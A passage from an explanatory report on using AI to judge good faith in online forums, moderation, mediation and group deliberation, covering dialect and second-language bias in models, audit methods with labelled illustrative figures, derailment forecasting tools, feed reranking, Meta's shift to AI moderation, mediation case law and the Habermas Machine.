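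An identity-swap test may miss the problem here, as it may with autistic writers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it.

### Which raters, from which country?

Labels depend on where the raters come from. In another experiment by Machino and colleagues, British and American participants gave the phrases similar politeness ratings overall, but their ratings differed systematically for some words, including "quite". Raters within one country differ too. A 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

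Local raters are an obvious remedy, and the taarof results support using them, since native speakers were right almost twice as often as non-Iranians when taarof was expected. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, Dando, Sandham and colleagues (2024) had 217 native Arabic speakers watch an interview in Arabic, and 79% of those who saw a truthful interview judged it correctly. But the study had no comparison group of outsiders, and truth bias alone could produce that result.

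Local raters must be people who know how the writer's community communicates. The raters who marked down learners of Japanese were native speakers living in Japan, who knew the language but were not familiar with how learners communicate in it. For second-language comments, a forum needs some raters who also learned the language as a second language.

### What to put in the prompt

Operators can also describe a community's norms in the prompt. Including twelve examples of taarof in the prompt raised Llama 3's accuracy from 37.2% to 57.6% where the custom applied. Further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5%, close to the level of native speakers. Tenzer and colleagues compared three prompts for translating workplace emails into Japanese. One only asked for a translation, another named a Japanese colleague as the recipient, and the third explained Japanese business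 norms. Tailoring the prompt to the culture could make the translations suit Japanese readers better.

When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory usage to their prompts, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions, so a culturally aware explanation doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a system that instead looks up relevant passages in material supplied by minority communities. This gives the model more context than a short definition, but according to the paper, little research has examined how well the method works for moderating content about minorities.

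Naming the writer's culture is riskier. Removing the words "in Iran" from the taarof scenarios made little difference to the larger models. When Kondapally and colleagues told models which dialect each tweet was in, the gap widened for two of the three models in side-by-side comparisons. The German study likewise found stronger negative associations when researchers named the dialect than when they only showed it. People may respond differently, since Sap and colleagues' annotators became more lenient when told about the dialect.

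Models also fill gaps in their knowledge with stereotypes. In one taarof scenario, a woman offered to pay for dinner, and GPT-4o refused because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". The custom did call for insisting on paying, regardless of the other person's sex, so GPT-4 could mark such a reply as correct even though the reason was wrong.

The operator usually doesn't know a user's background, and guessing it from their writing would be profiling. It seems better to describe the norm in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. For example, the operator could write, "Some people use 'it may be possible' as a polite refusal. If both readings fit, answer 'cannot tell'." Nobody appears to have tested such a prompt on judgments of good faith, so a forum would have to test it itself.

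### One message in four versions

An audit can begin with one honest request for a source. Every version below contains the same two statements and the same request.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard English | "That's a newspaper article. Nobody has posted the study yet. Do you have a link?" |
| African American English | "That's a newspaper article. Ain't nobody posted the study yet. You got a link?" |
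| Learner's English | "This is article from newspaper. Nobody posted the study yet. You have link?" |
| Deferential English | "Thank you for your kindness. This is a newspaper article, and nobody has posted the study yet. If it is no trouble, might I ask for a link?" |

The second version contains "ain't nobody" because *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that this kind of double negative was the strongest trigger of dialect bias in six open models. However, the paper tested how models continue a text, not how they judge its author.

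These sentences only illustrate the method. In a real audit, speakers of each variety should write the messages, and others should put them into standard English, much as native speakers did with the Japanese emails. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used a model to write versions in two Nigerian varieties of English, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. But the paper acknowledges that model-written sentences reflect what a model has learned about a variety.

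Reviewers also need to check that every version keeps the same reasons and degree of certainty. This is hardest for indirect language. When Li and colleagues had a model turn direct statements into hints, both reviewers thought the meaning had survived in only 8% of cases.

Suppose the tester collects 200 honest messages and 200 bad-faith ones, each from a different person, in the practice forum described earlier. The system judges all four versions of each message. These results are made up.

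| Version | Honest messages flagged | Bad-faith messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 20 (10%) | 160 (80%) |
| African American English | 34 (17%) | 156 (78%) |
| Learner's English | 44 (22%) | 130 (65%) |
| Deferential English | 18 (9%) | 90 (45%) |

Between the standard and learner's versions, suppose that 30 honest messages gained a flag and 6 lost one. The gap is (30 − 6) / 200, or 12 percentage points. Because the same messages appear in both versions, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

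1.96 × √(30 + 6 − (30 − 6)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.056

The true gap is therefore probably between 6 and 18 points. For African American English, if 24 messages gained a flag and 10 lost one, the gap is 7 points, with an interval from about 1 to 13. The tester should run the standard version twice here too, because in the Werewolf games, 14% to 16% of votes changed when the researchers replayed a day without rewording anything.

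The system is least accurate at judging deferential writers. It flags few of their messages of any kind, so it rarely flags the honest ones but misses more than half of the bad-faith ones. A sealion could take advantage of this, and the people he targets would get little protection. An auditor who looked only at false positives would miss the problem and conclude that the system treats deferential writers best.

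Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, found the same problem in real systems that detect hateful content. They tested five systems in eleven languages and compared how well the systems and individual native speakers separated harmful from harmless messages. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Some of the languages in which a system performed worst looked the most fairly treated when the researchers counted only false positives. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew.

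A stricter threshold won't correct a bias like the one against learners' English, so the system has to get better at telling learners' honest messages from their bad-faith ones. Labels from people who know how learners write might help, and so might showing the system more of the thread.

The operator should test each language separately, even if the prompt is the same. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that asking models to reason step by step often produced many more false accusations of deception in German than in English. If the system ranks replies, the tester should also show it different versions of the same reply side by side.

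After fixing a problem, the operator needs new messages for the final test, because a prompt adjusted until it passes on one set may fail on another. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how models decide consumer complaints, provides an example. Its researchers settled on their analysis after exploring 2,000 complaints, each rewritten in 36 styles, then ran it once on 1,000 complaints that no model had yet rewritten or scored.

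## Choosing what the score does in forums and feeds

A bad-faith score harms nobody until someone acts on it. If a system gives the third "Do you have a source for that?" in a thread a score of 0.83, the operator could send the writer a private note, alert a moderator, move the comment down the thread, remove it or ban the writer. If the score is wrong, an honest person may lose a few seconds or their place in the community, depending on the action. The table lists the actions from mildest to most severe.

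| Action | Cost of a mistake to an honest writer | Can the writer notice? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private note | A little time and annoyance, or a decision not to post | Yes, at once | A small trial of warnings about hostility |
| Flag for a moderator | Nothing if the moderator checks, a false accusation if not | Usually not | An experiment on accusing people of lying |
| Lower ranking | Readers and replies | Rarely | A large experiment on partisan hostility |
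| Removal | The comment and whatever it added | Usually | A company's figures on scams and other violations |
| Ban | Every future comment, and perhaps a reputation | Yes | No direct test |

None of this evidence concerns judgments of good faith.

### How software forecasts hostility

The best-tested private notes warn people that a discussion may be about to turn hostile. Researchers call this "derailment", meaning that a civil conversation ends in a personal attack, not that someone deliberately changes the subject.

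Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built a forecasting model called CRAFT in two stages. The model first learned how conversations usually develop from more than 600,000 unlabelled Reddit discussions. It then trained on labelled discussions from r/changemyview, half of which had ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. CRAFT turns each comment into a list of numbers, combines the lists in order, and estimates the probability that the next comment will be an attack. It updates the estimate after every comment and gives a warning once the estimate passes a threshold.

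In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the speed-limit thread, two Wikipedia editors disagree about when a Belgian political crisis began. One asks for reliable sources, gets a dismissive answer and asks again. No single comment is offensive, but the conversation later ends in a personal attack. The forecast covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't identify who will make the attack or who is at fault. An honest person could set off the warning just by receiving dismissive answers.

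On Wikipedia, CRAFT's correct warnings came an average of three comments before the attack, and more than half came at least three hours before it, which would often give a moderator time to step in. But *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on a larger set of r/changemyview discussions and found that CRAFT wrongly warned about 55.5% of those that stayed civil. The most accurate model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, was right 71.0% of the time and wrongly warned about 34.2% of the civil discussions. Half of the test discussions turned hostile. In a forum where only 5% do, about one in ten of the Gemma 2 model's warnings would be correct.

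Human volunteers raised fewer false alarms than Gemma 2 in *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026). The nine volunteers read discussions one comment at a time and decided after each whether to warn that the discussion would turn hostile. In the second round, they raised alarms in 15.6% of the civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for Gemma 2 on the same sample. However, the volunteers' figure comes from only seven mistakes in 45 discussions, and they caught just 56% of the discussions that turned hostile.

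The volunteers' advantage came mainly from knowing when to wait. After 61% of the model's alarms, its own estimate of the tension fell with the next comment. This happened after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms. Kim and colleagues therefore had the model simulate possible replies and hold back its alarm if a recovery seemed plausible, which substantially reduced false alarms without lowering overall accuracy. Waiting would also help in a dispute about sources, because the next comment may contain the link.

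A forum would still need to test any forecasting model on its own threads. According to *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), researchers have done little work on adapting these models to new communities.

### The ConvoWizard trial

In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested ConvoWizard, a browser extension that used CRAFT to warn people about tension as they wrote. When someone on r/changemyview clicked "reply", the extension showed whether the discussion was already tense. It then scored the draft every five seconds, showing red if the draft seemed likely to add tension and green if it seemed likely to reduce it. The researchers worded the messages to avoid blaming users or telling them what to post.

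Forty-seven people used the extension for a month and answered a survey. Fourteen of them completed two more months, during which the extension randomly turned its warnings on for some posts and off for others. The researchers compared 334 pairs of replies, matching each reply written with warnings to one the same person wrote without them at a similar level of risk. The table covers discussions that CRAFT classified as at risk.

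| | Warnings off | Warnings on |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent writing a reply | 174 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Replies classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% |

A draft's risk score tended to fall as the person wrote when warnings were on and to rise when they were off, but both correlations were tiny (−0.06 and 0.05). The score also came from the same model that gave the warnings. The trial therefore shows that people adjusted their drafts to the tool, but it didn't measure whether their discussions ended better.

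Participants said they asked the extra questions to reduce tension. If a system combines such warnings with a bad-faith score that treats repeated questions as a sign of sealioning, it could penalise people for asking the questions that the warnings had encouraged.

In the survey, 77% of participants found the feedback on their drafts at least somewhat useful, and 54% said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. But 62% said false warnings were a common problem, and one complained that the extension "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension". The participants had volunteered for a study about civility, so other users might be less patient. Chang and colleagues also warn that such tools could discourage disagreement or police the tone of some groups more than others.

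The trial gives modest support to private notes about tension. A note reading "Your reply appears to be in bad faith" is different because it accuses the writer, even if nobody else sees it. When someone asks for a source again, a note could instead say, "You have asked this before. What was missing from the answer?" An honest person can answer that question, and it does little harm if the system was wrong.

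### AI advice and readiness to accuse

A flag that only moderators can see does no harm by itself. Wikipedia's reviewer filters work this way and leave the decision to a person. But the flag can do harm if moderators follow it instead of checking it.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested how people respond to such advice. They asked people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. It was right 67% of the time, recognising 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

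The judges were in four groups of 510. One group saw no AI advice, one always saw it, and one could buy it for five pence. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| AI advice | Accusations | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Available for a fee | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Showing the classifier's advice to everyone led to 57 more accusations than in the group without advice, and nearly all of the increase came from correct accusations. Offering the advice for a fee led to 64 more, about a third of them wrong. The difference in wrong accusations between the two groups with advice could be chance, but the groups differed much more clearly in how often they acted on the advice. When the classifier called a statement a lie, 85% of those who had paid for the advice made an accusation, compared with 40%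 of those who had received it automatically.

In the fourth group, people could ask for the advice, but the researchers withheld it. Those who asked didn't accuse significantly more often than those who didn't ask. This suggests that the advice, rather than a suspicious nature, made the buyers more willing to accuse.

A moderator who consults a tool about a user they already suspect resembles the people who paid. Most forum users are honest, so a larger share of the classifier's accusations would be false there. Moderators might be more careful than paid strangers, since they know their regular members and may have to defend their decisions. Even so, it seems sensible for moderators to use the score only to decide which threads to read first. The system can show them the earlier answers and the repeated question, but hide the score until they have recorded a view.

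### Moving posts down a feed

The strongest experimental evidence is for lower ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of US users during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), describes the method in detail.

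The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes to feeds for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in a test of seeing fewer polarising posts and 529 were in a test of seeing more. Each test had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. In the first test, the extension moved an average of 85 posts a day down each treated participant's feed, which cut their exposure to polarising posts by 91%.

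Afterwards, people who had seen fewer polarising posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder. Seeing fewer also reduced anger and sadness while people were reading, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. There was no significant change in how much people used X. The effects were small and measured over a short period, among Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some political posts.

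The model scored what posts expressed, not whether their authors were sincere. A hostile post got the same score whether its author believed it or only wanted to provoke people, and a courteous sealion's posts would have stayed near the top. This is a good reason to copy the design, because an operator can reduce hostility in a feed without claiming to know anyone's motive. Bluesky's ranking model, by contrast, also tries to detect bad faith.

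The experiment also measured the effect on readers but not on the people whose posts moved down. Those people lost prominence only in the feeds of a few hundred participants, but they could lose most of their audience if a platform ranked everyone's feed this way. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the researchers didn't remove anything, partly because of concerns about censorship. But ranking a reply so low that nobody scrolls down to it has much the same effect as removing it.

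About 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X. This made the experiment more reliable, since people who guess its purpose may change their answers. On a working platform, mistakes would be hard to find if users didn't notice the ranking's effects. In the speed-limit thread, someone whose third request has sunk to the bottom may conclude that nobody has the study, and so not know there is a decision to appeal.

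### Meta's move to AI moderation

When a platform removes a comment, readers lose it. The largest current change in how platforms do this is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to use each system only after that system had consistently performed better than current methods. Meta said that in early tests the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

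Meta quickly shifted its content review toward AI. In June, Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported, citing the news site Axios, that AI was already doing half of the company's content review. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that Meta was sending more of its requests for human review to language models.

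In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was a "mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints. They said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. They also said users found it harder than before to get such mistakes corrected. Meta denied that its moderation was failing. It said that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average while finding 10% more violations, and that users could appeal.

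Both accounts could be true. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of cases in every language. AI lowers the rate to 8% in the languages that account for 90% of posts, but raises it to 15% in the others. The overall rate falls to 8.7%, a drop of 13%, even though the rate in the other languages rises by 50%. A lower average therefore doesn't rule out more mistakes in particular languages. Meta gave only averages in its reply, and the employees' complaints don't show how common the mistakes are.

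The tests are also weak evidence of how well AI can judge arguments. Meta's announcement focused on scams, illegal content and other severe violations. Investigators can often check whether a website is a fake shop, but they can't check in the same way whether someone really wants to read a study. An operator who cites Meta's figures to justify removing "bad-faith" comments would be applying them to a much harder task.

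No published study appears to have tested bans based on AI judgments of good faith. Even Meta says people will keep a key role when users appeal disabled accounts. A ban also makes an error harder to discover, because the user can no longer post anything that might show the judgment was wrong.

### How people adapt to the judge

Once people can see how a system responds, they can learn what it rewards. One ConvoWizard participant wrote, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." Another avoided negative words and the word "you", whether or not the message was confrontational, and said this didn't change the substance of the message. These participants were acting in good faith, but someone acting in bad faith could use the same method or ask a language model to do the rewording.

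Chang and colleagues expected trolls to misuse the tool, for example by trying to write comments that triggered a warning, so they admitted only people with an established history on r/changemyview and gave each participant a separate login. A forum that offers such feedback to everyone loses this protection. A user who posts every day would also get far more practice with the tool than a newcomer with one honest question.

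A system gets worse as people adapt to it, even if nobody changes the software. In the made-up forum from earlier, the system catches 80 of 100 bad-faith comments and wrongly flags 90 good-faith ones. Suppose half of the bad-faith comments now come from people who have learned courteous wording, and the system catches only 20% of those. It then catches 50 of the 100 and still wrongly flags 90 good-faith comments. Precision falls from 47% to 36%, which means nearly two-thirds of the flagged comments were made in good faith.

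Many of those honest people will be blunt, literal-minded or writing in a second language. They may not know which words caused the problem, or may see no reason to change a comment that was accurate and sincere. A skilled provoker can also stay polite until the target loses her temper, and the system then flags the target instead.

Hiding the scores would slow this kind of learning, but it would also prevent honest users from correcting a misunderstanding. A better defence is to judge something that bad-faith users can't easily imitate without behaving better. The rule suggested earlier does this by penalising only people who ignore an answer, however politely they write. A sealion who starts reading the answers and explaining what is missing is much less of a burden. He could still move on to a new question each time, so a forum may also need to limit how many requests one person can make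 of another.

### The case for acting anyway

These problems don't make inaction fair. The person answering a sealion is losing time now, and she may leave before any moderator is certain of his motives. In the ConvoWizard survey, 62% of participants said they were less likely to join a discussion if they thought it might turn uncivil. A forum that does nothing therefore also loses honest contributions, though moderators can't see the comments people decided not to write.

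Moderators need help as well. Many are volunteers, and Chang and colleagues cite research linking the volume of moderation work to overwork and stress. If checking a comment takes 30 seconds, reading all 1,000 comments in the made-up forum would take more than eight hours. Reading only the 170 that the system flagged would take less than an hour and a half and would turn up 80 of the 100 in bad faith. Reading 170 comments at random would turn up 17 on average. A system that is wrong about more than half of its flags can therefore still be very useful for deciding what to read first.

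The same system would be indefensible if it automatically removed all 170 comments, because 90 of them are honest. Acting on the score is therefore easiest to justify for private notes and moderator flags, where a person can still correct a mistake before it does much damage. For ranking, an operator can use visible features such as hostility or repetition and tell users that it does. Removing comments or banning users requires a rule about conduct and a decision by someone who has read the thread.

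In the speed-limit thread, the third request might first trigger the private note asking what was missing from the answer. If the user explains that they want the study behind the newspaper article, the matter is settled. If they ask again without explaining, the system can refer the thread to a moderator, who may find that nobody posted the study. If someone did, the moderator can tell the user to stop asking. If the user asks again after that, the moderator can remove the request for breaking a clear instruction, without deciding whether it was sincere.

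## Using AI in mediation and group deliberation

Mediators are neutral people who help others settle a dispute, usually without power to impose a solution. Mediation ends if either side walks out, whereas a forum can carry on after banning someone. A mediator who doubts a party's sincerity may press that party harder to settle, and a party who senses the doubt may stop trusting the mediator. Some courts also let mediators report a party for bad faith, which can lead to penalties.

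### What courts count as good faith

One such report led to *In Re A.T. Reynolds & Sons, Inc* (Pauley, 2011), a case over a utility bill of about $35,000. A company claimed the bank Wells Fargo had agreed to pay the bill itself but used money from a bankrupt firm's account. In 2009 a bankruptcy court in New York sent the dispute to mediation.

The mediator reported Wells Fargo for bad faith, complaining that the bank had objected to an open-ended agenda, asked who would attend and kept repeating that it wouldn't pay. When the bank tried to find out what the mediation would cover, he had replied, "we will go where the river takes us." The bankruptcy court held the bank and its law firm in contempt and sanctioned them. But it made no findings about the dispute itself, so it penalised the bank for sticking to a position that may have been correct.

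Judge William Pauley reversed the decision on appeal. The bankruptcy court had said that good faith requires "risk analysis", or weighing the chance of losing. Pauley replied that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to distinguish a party that refuses to consider a risk from one that considers it and decides it is zero, as the bank's representative testified he had done.

Pauley limited the test to things a court can check: whether the party attended, submitted the required documents beforehand and sent someone with authority to settle. He left open an exception for dishonesty, fraud or another improper purpose. Under this standard, good faith requires less in mediation than in argument, because a party may arrive determined not to pay and wait for someone to change its mind.

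He also had practical concerns that the threat of penalties can push people into settlements they don't want, and that investigating how someone took part can expose what they said in confidence. The bankruptcy judge had tried to protect confidentiality by telling witnesses to speak in general terms. This kept her from hearing some of the relevant facts, and she still learned some confidential ones.

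Most courts that Pauley reviewed had declined to find bad faith in how a party took part in mediation. In an Iowa case, behaviour that ranged "between acrimony and truculency" didn't justify sanctions. A federal court in Nebraska did find bad faith, but it could point to specific things the party had done. She had given the other side five minutes to make a serious offer, stopped the mediator from explaining the offers and ended the mediation.

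Supporters of a broader duty of good faith argue that without one, people will turn up and do the minimum. That costs the other side, who may have paid a lawyer to attend. But *Good Faith Mediation in the Federal Courts*, a 2011 law review article, asks how a court can compel good faith from people who don't want to settle, when mediation depends on voluntary agreement. According to a New Mexico court opinion on NMOneSource, a section of the American Bar Association has called on courts to re-examine their rules for penalizing bad faith in mediation.

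An AI system could easily repeat the mediator's mistake. A literal-minded person may want an exact agenda and give the same answer whenever asked the same question. If a system classified this as stalling and sent the judge a score based on that, the person might have to reveal confidential discussions to rebut it. A mediation service should therefore never send such a score to a court.

### Language models as mediators

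Studies of AI mediators have mostly tested whether models can choose a sensible response to a dispute and word it well. For *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 short disputes and had people and GPT-4o respond to them. Both first chose from 13 types of intervention listed in a Canadian government guide, such as encouraging people to exchange information or suggesting a break. Both then wrote messages, with GPT-4o using the types the people had chosen. Evaluators compared the results without knowing which were the model's.

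The evaluators preferred GPT-4o's choice of intervention in 22 disputes and the human choice in 19, and saw no difference in nine. They rated its messages as good as or better than the human ones in 84% of disputes. The people it was compared with misunderstood disputes more often than the model did, and were rated lower for saying who was at fault. However, these people were members of the research team with no training in mediation, and none was a native English speaker. The study therefore doesn't show how GPT-4o, now an old model, compares with a professional mediator.

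None of the 13 interventions involves judging sincerity. One group of disputes included repeated requests for more information about an undelivered order. The researchers classed these as "confusion", which is more charitable than calling them sealioning and gives a mediator something to clear up.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied 164 live disputes in which a person playing a seller argued with GPT-4o, playing the buyer, over a refund for a basketball jersey. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. In the AI condition, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after each message, and the full model wrote to the parties if the rating was above 7.

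Disputes ended without agreement 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none. Differences this small could be due to chance. Sellers' average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI's messages, but did not change significantly with human mediators. Another language model produced these scores by combining its ratings of anger, fear and sadness. Its ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness, so the finding is only modest evidence of a calming effect.

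Mediators were instructed to consider stepping in when they saw personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding or unreasonable demands, or when someone asked for help. The instructions didn't include insincerity, and a sincere person can still make an unreasonable demand.

The experiment also suggests why sincerity would be hard to judge in a negotiation. Sellers privately divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most to them, and the mediator could see the results. When sellers did this again after the dispute, their two allocations correlated only moderately (0.58 on average). A system that compared people's private priorities with their later statements could mistake a change of mind for dishonesty. Negotiators also have legitimate reasons to hide how much they would accept.

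Newer projects test a wider range of disputes. *ProMediConv* (2026) measures how mediation changes the parties' states in 972 Chinese legal cases, and finds persistent limitations in current models. *SoCRATES* (2026) varies five social and cognitive factors one at a time to find where an AI mediator fails. *CC-Mediation* (2026) covers conflicts between cultures, but people judged that only 74% of a sample of its reference messages followed the intended strategy. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) applies AI mediation to online flame wars, using simulated users and a comparison with human mediators.

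Companies are already selling AI-assisted dispute resolution. A company announcement carried by Business Standard, *Jupitice's AI-powered ODR Platform Crosses 1.16 Lakh Resolved Disputes, 80,000+ Hearings* (2026), says that the Indian platform has resolved over 116,000 cases with a network of more than 3,000 arbitrators and conciliators, but the number of cases doesn't show whether they were resolved fairly. A press release dated December 4, *Resolution.inc Announces Launch of AI-Powered Dispute Resolution Platform* (2026), describes a service that offers mediation to businesses, their customers and AI agents.

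None of these studies or services appears to judge whether a party is sincere, but an AI mediator could still treat people unequally because of how they write. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 open models on requests for writing help and found that less fluent English led to worse responses. A one-point rise in fluency on a four-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality on a five-point scale. If each point of fluency has the same effect, the gap between the least and most fluent writers would be 0.12 to 0.42 points. That gap is small for a single message, but it could add up over the dozens of messages a mediation can involve.

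### The EU AI Act and dispute resolution

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. According to the law firm Aceris Law, draft European Commission guidelines count mediation as alternative dispute resolution. One of the guidelines' conditions for high-risk status is that a dispute resolution body uses the system in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A binding settlement would normally have such effects, but removing a comment from an ordinary forum wouldn't meet this condition.

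Whether a system is high-risk also depends on what it does. Software that only schedules meetings is unlikely to be high-risk, but a system that assesses whether someone's account is believable comes closer to interpreting facts. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow tasks, but not if they profile people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's reliability or behaviour, so a system that scores sincerity would probably not be exempt.

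The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Providers will then have to manage risks, keep logs, meet accuracy standards and design their systems so that people can oversee them. A mediation service that buys a system before then would be wise to ask the provider for evidence of these measures.

### Deliberation without judging motive

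Group deliberation tools differ in how much they depend on participants being sincere. Polis, an online consultation tool, depends on it less than most because participants can't reply to each other. They submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups people who voted alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them.

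A sealion on Polis can't repeatedly ask one person for a source. They can submit a misleading statement, but others can vote against it. Someone who opened many accounts could still distort the results, but organisers can address this by checking that each participant is a real person.

Voting also helps people who write little or find writing in a second language difficult, although they still have to understand the statements. People who read literally may have more trouble. Suppose a resident supports lower speed limits but disagrees with "A 20 mph limit is always safer" because of the word "always". Polis records the same vote for her as for someone who opposes any limit. Organisers can reduce the problem by avoiding absolute words and putting only one claim in each statement. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out the wider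 limitation that such tools do little with people's reasons.

Stanford's online deliberation platform hosts video discussions, manages speaking turns and prompts people who have said little. Everyone gets a turn whatever their motive, so a person who wants to exhaust the others has less opportunity. In a 2023 study cited by Tessler and colleagues, participants rated these discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

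Those ratings are averages and don't show how well the platform works for people who are easily misread. A prompt to speak may help someone who can't find a gap in the conversation, but it may pressure someone who is translating a thought or needs longer to answer. The platform could let people choose "not yet" or reply in writing, and treat neither as a sign of disengagement.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common statement

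The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, depends more on people being sincere because it works from their written opinions. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people could reach agreement through rational discussion under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. The process had five steps.

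1. Each person privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafted possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chose among them by a simulated election.
4. Participants ranked the statements they received and criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements using the criticisms, and participants ranked those and chose between the old winner and the new one.

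In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's first statements with statements by human mediators, who had some training for the task but weren't professionals. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. Its statements were longer on average, but Tessler and colleagues found that participants still endorsed them more after adjusting for length.

The process also increased agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, but didn't change when people only read each other's opinions. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so part of the benefit may come from the process rather than from AI. A trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population produced similar results.

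The system gave minority views at least a proportional share of influence. People with the less popular opinion made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Because "minority" here refers only to opinion, the result doesn't show whether the system represented terse or second-language writers as well as fluent writers who held the same opinion.

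Tessler and colleagues (2026) recognise that the second model may misjudge the preferences of people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. Suppose four members of a group are evenly split between two drafts about speed limits, and the fifth has written only, "I would accept a lower limit near the schools, but nowhere else." If the model interprets this as general support for lower limits, the wrong draft may win the simulated election. She can object in the next round, but she would have to write more, and she may be the member who finds writing hardest.

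The paper suggests showing people the model's predictions so they can correct them, and including a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. Both would help participants, provided the questions are short and the model can detect when its predictions are uncertain. The system could also summarize each opinion and let the person who gave it confirm or correct the summary.

The Habermas Machine relies on participants being sincere but doesn't check whether they are. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues wrote that users must be prepared to contribute in good faith. In their 2026 paper, they leave methods for detecting insincere contributions to future research and ask whether people would still take part honestly if the outcome affected real policy.

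Designers may do better to make dishonesty less rewarding than to try to detect it. For example, the system chooses a draft using only the order in which it predicts each person would rank the drafts, so people gain less by pretending to hate a statement than they would if strength of feeling counted.

Others question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus, so optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues had already responded to part of this criticism, noting that a group statement can also record disagreement. But the participants in their study never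 spoke to each other, so they had little chance to build the trust they might need to carry out a decision.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since reading, writing and returning to a discussion take time. This could help people who find writing tiring, but a representative that misunderstands a short instruction could repeat the mistake throughout the debate.

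### What a summary leaves out

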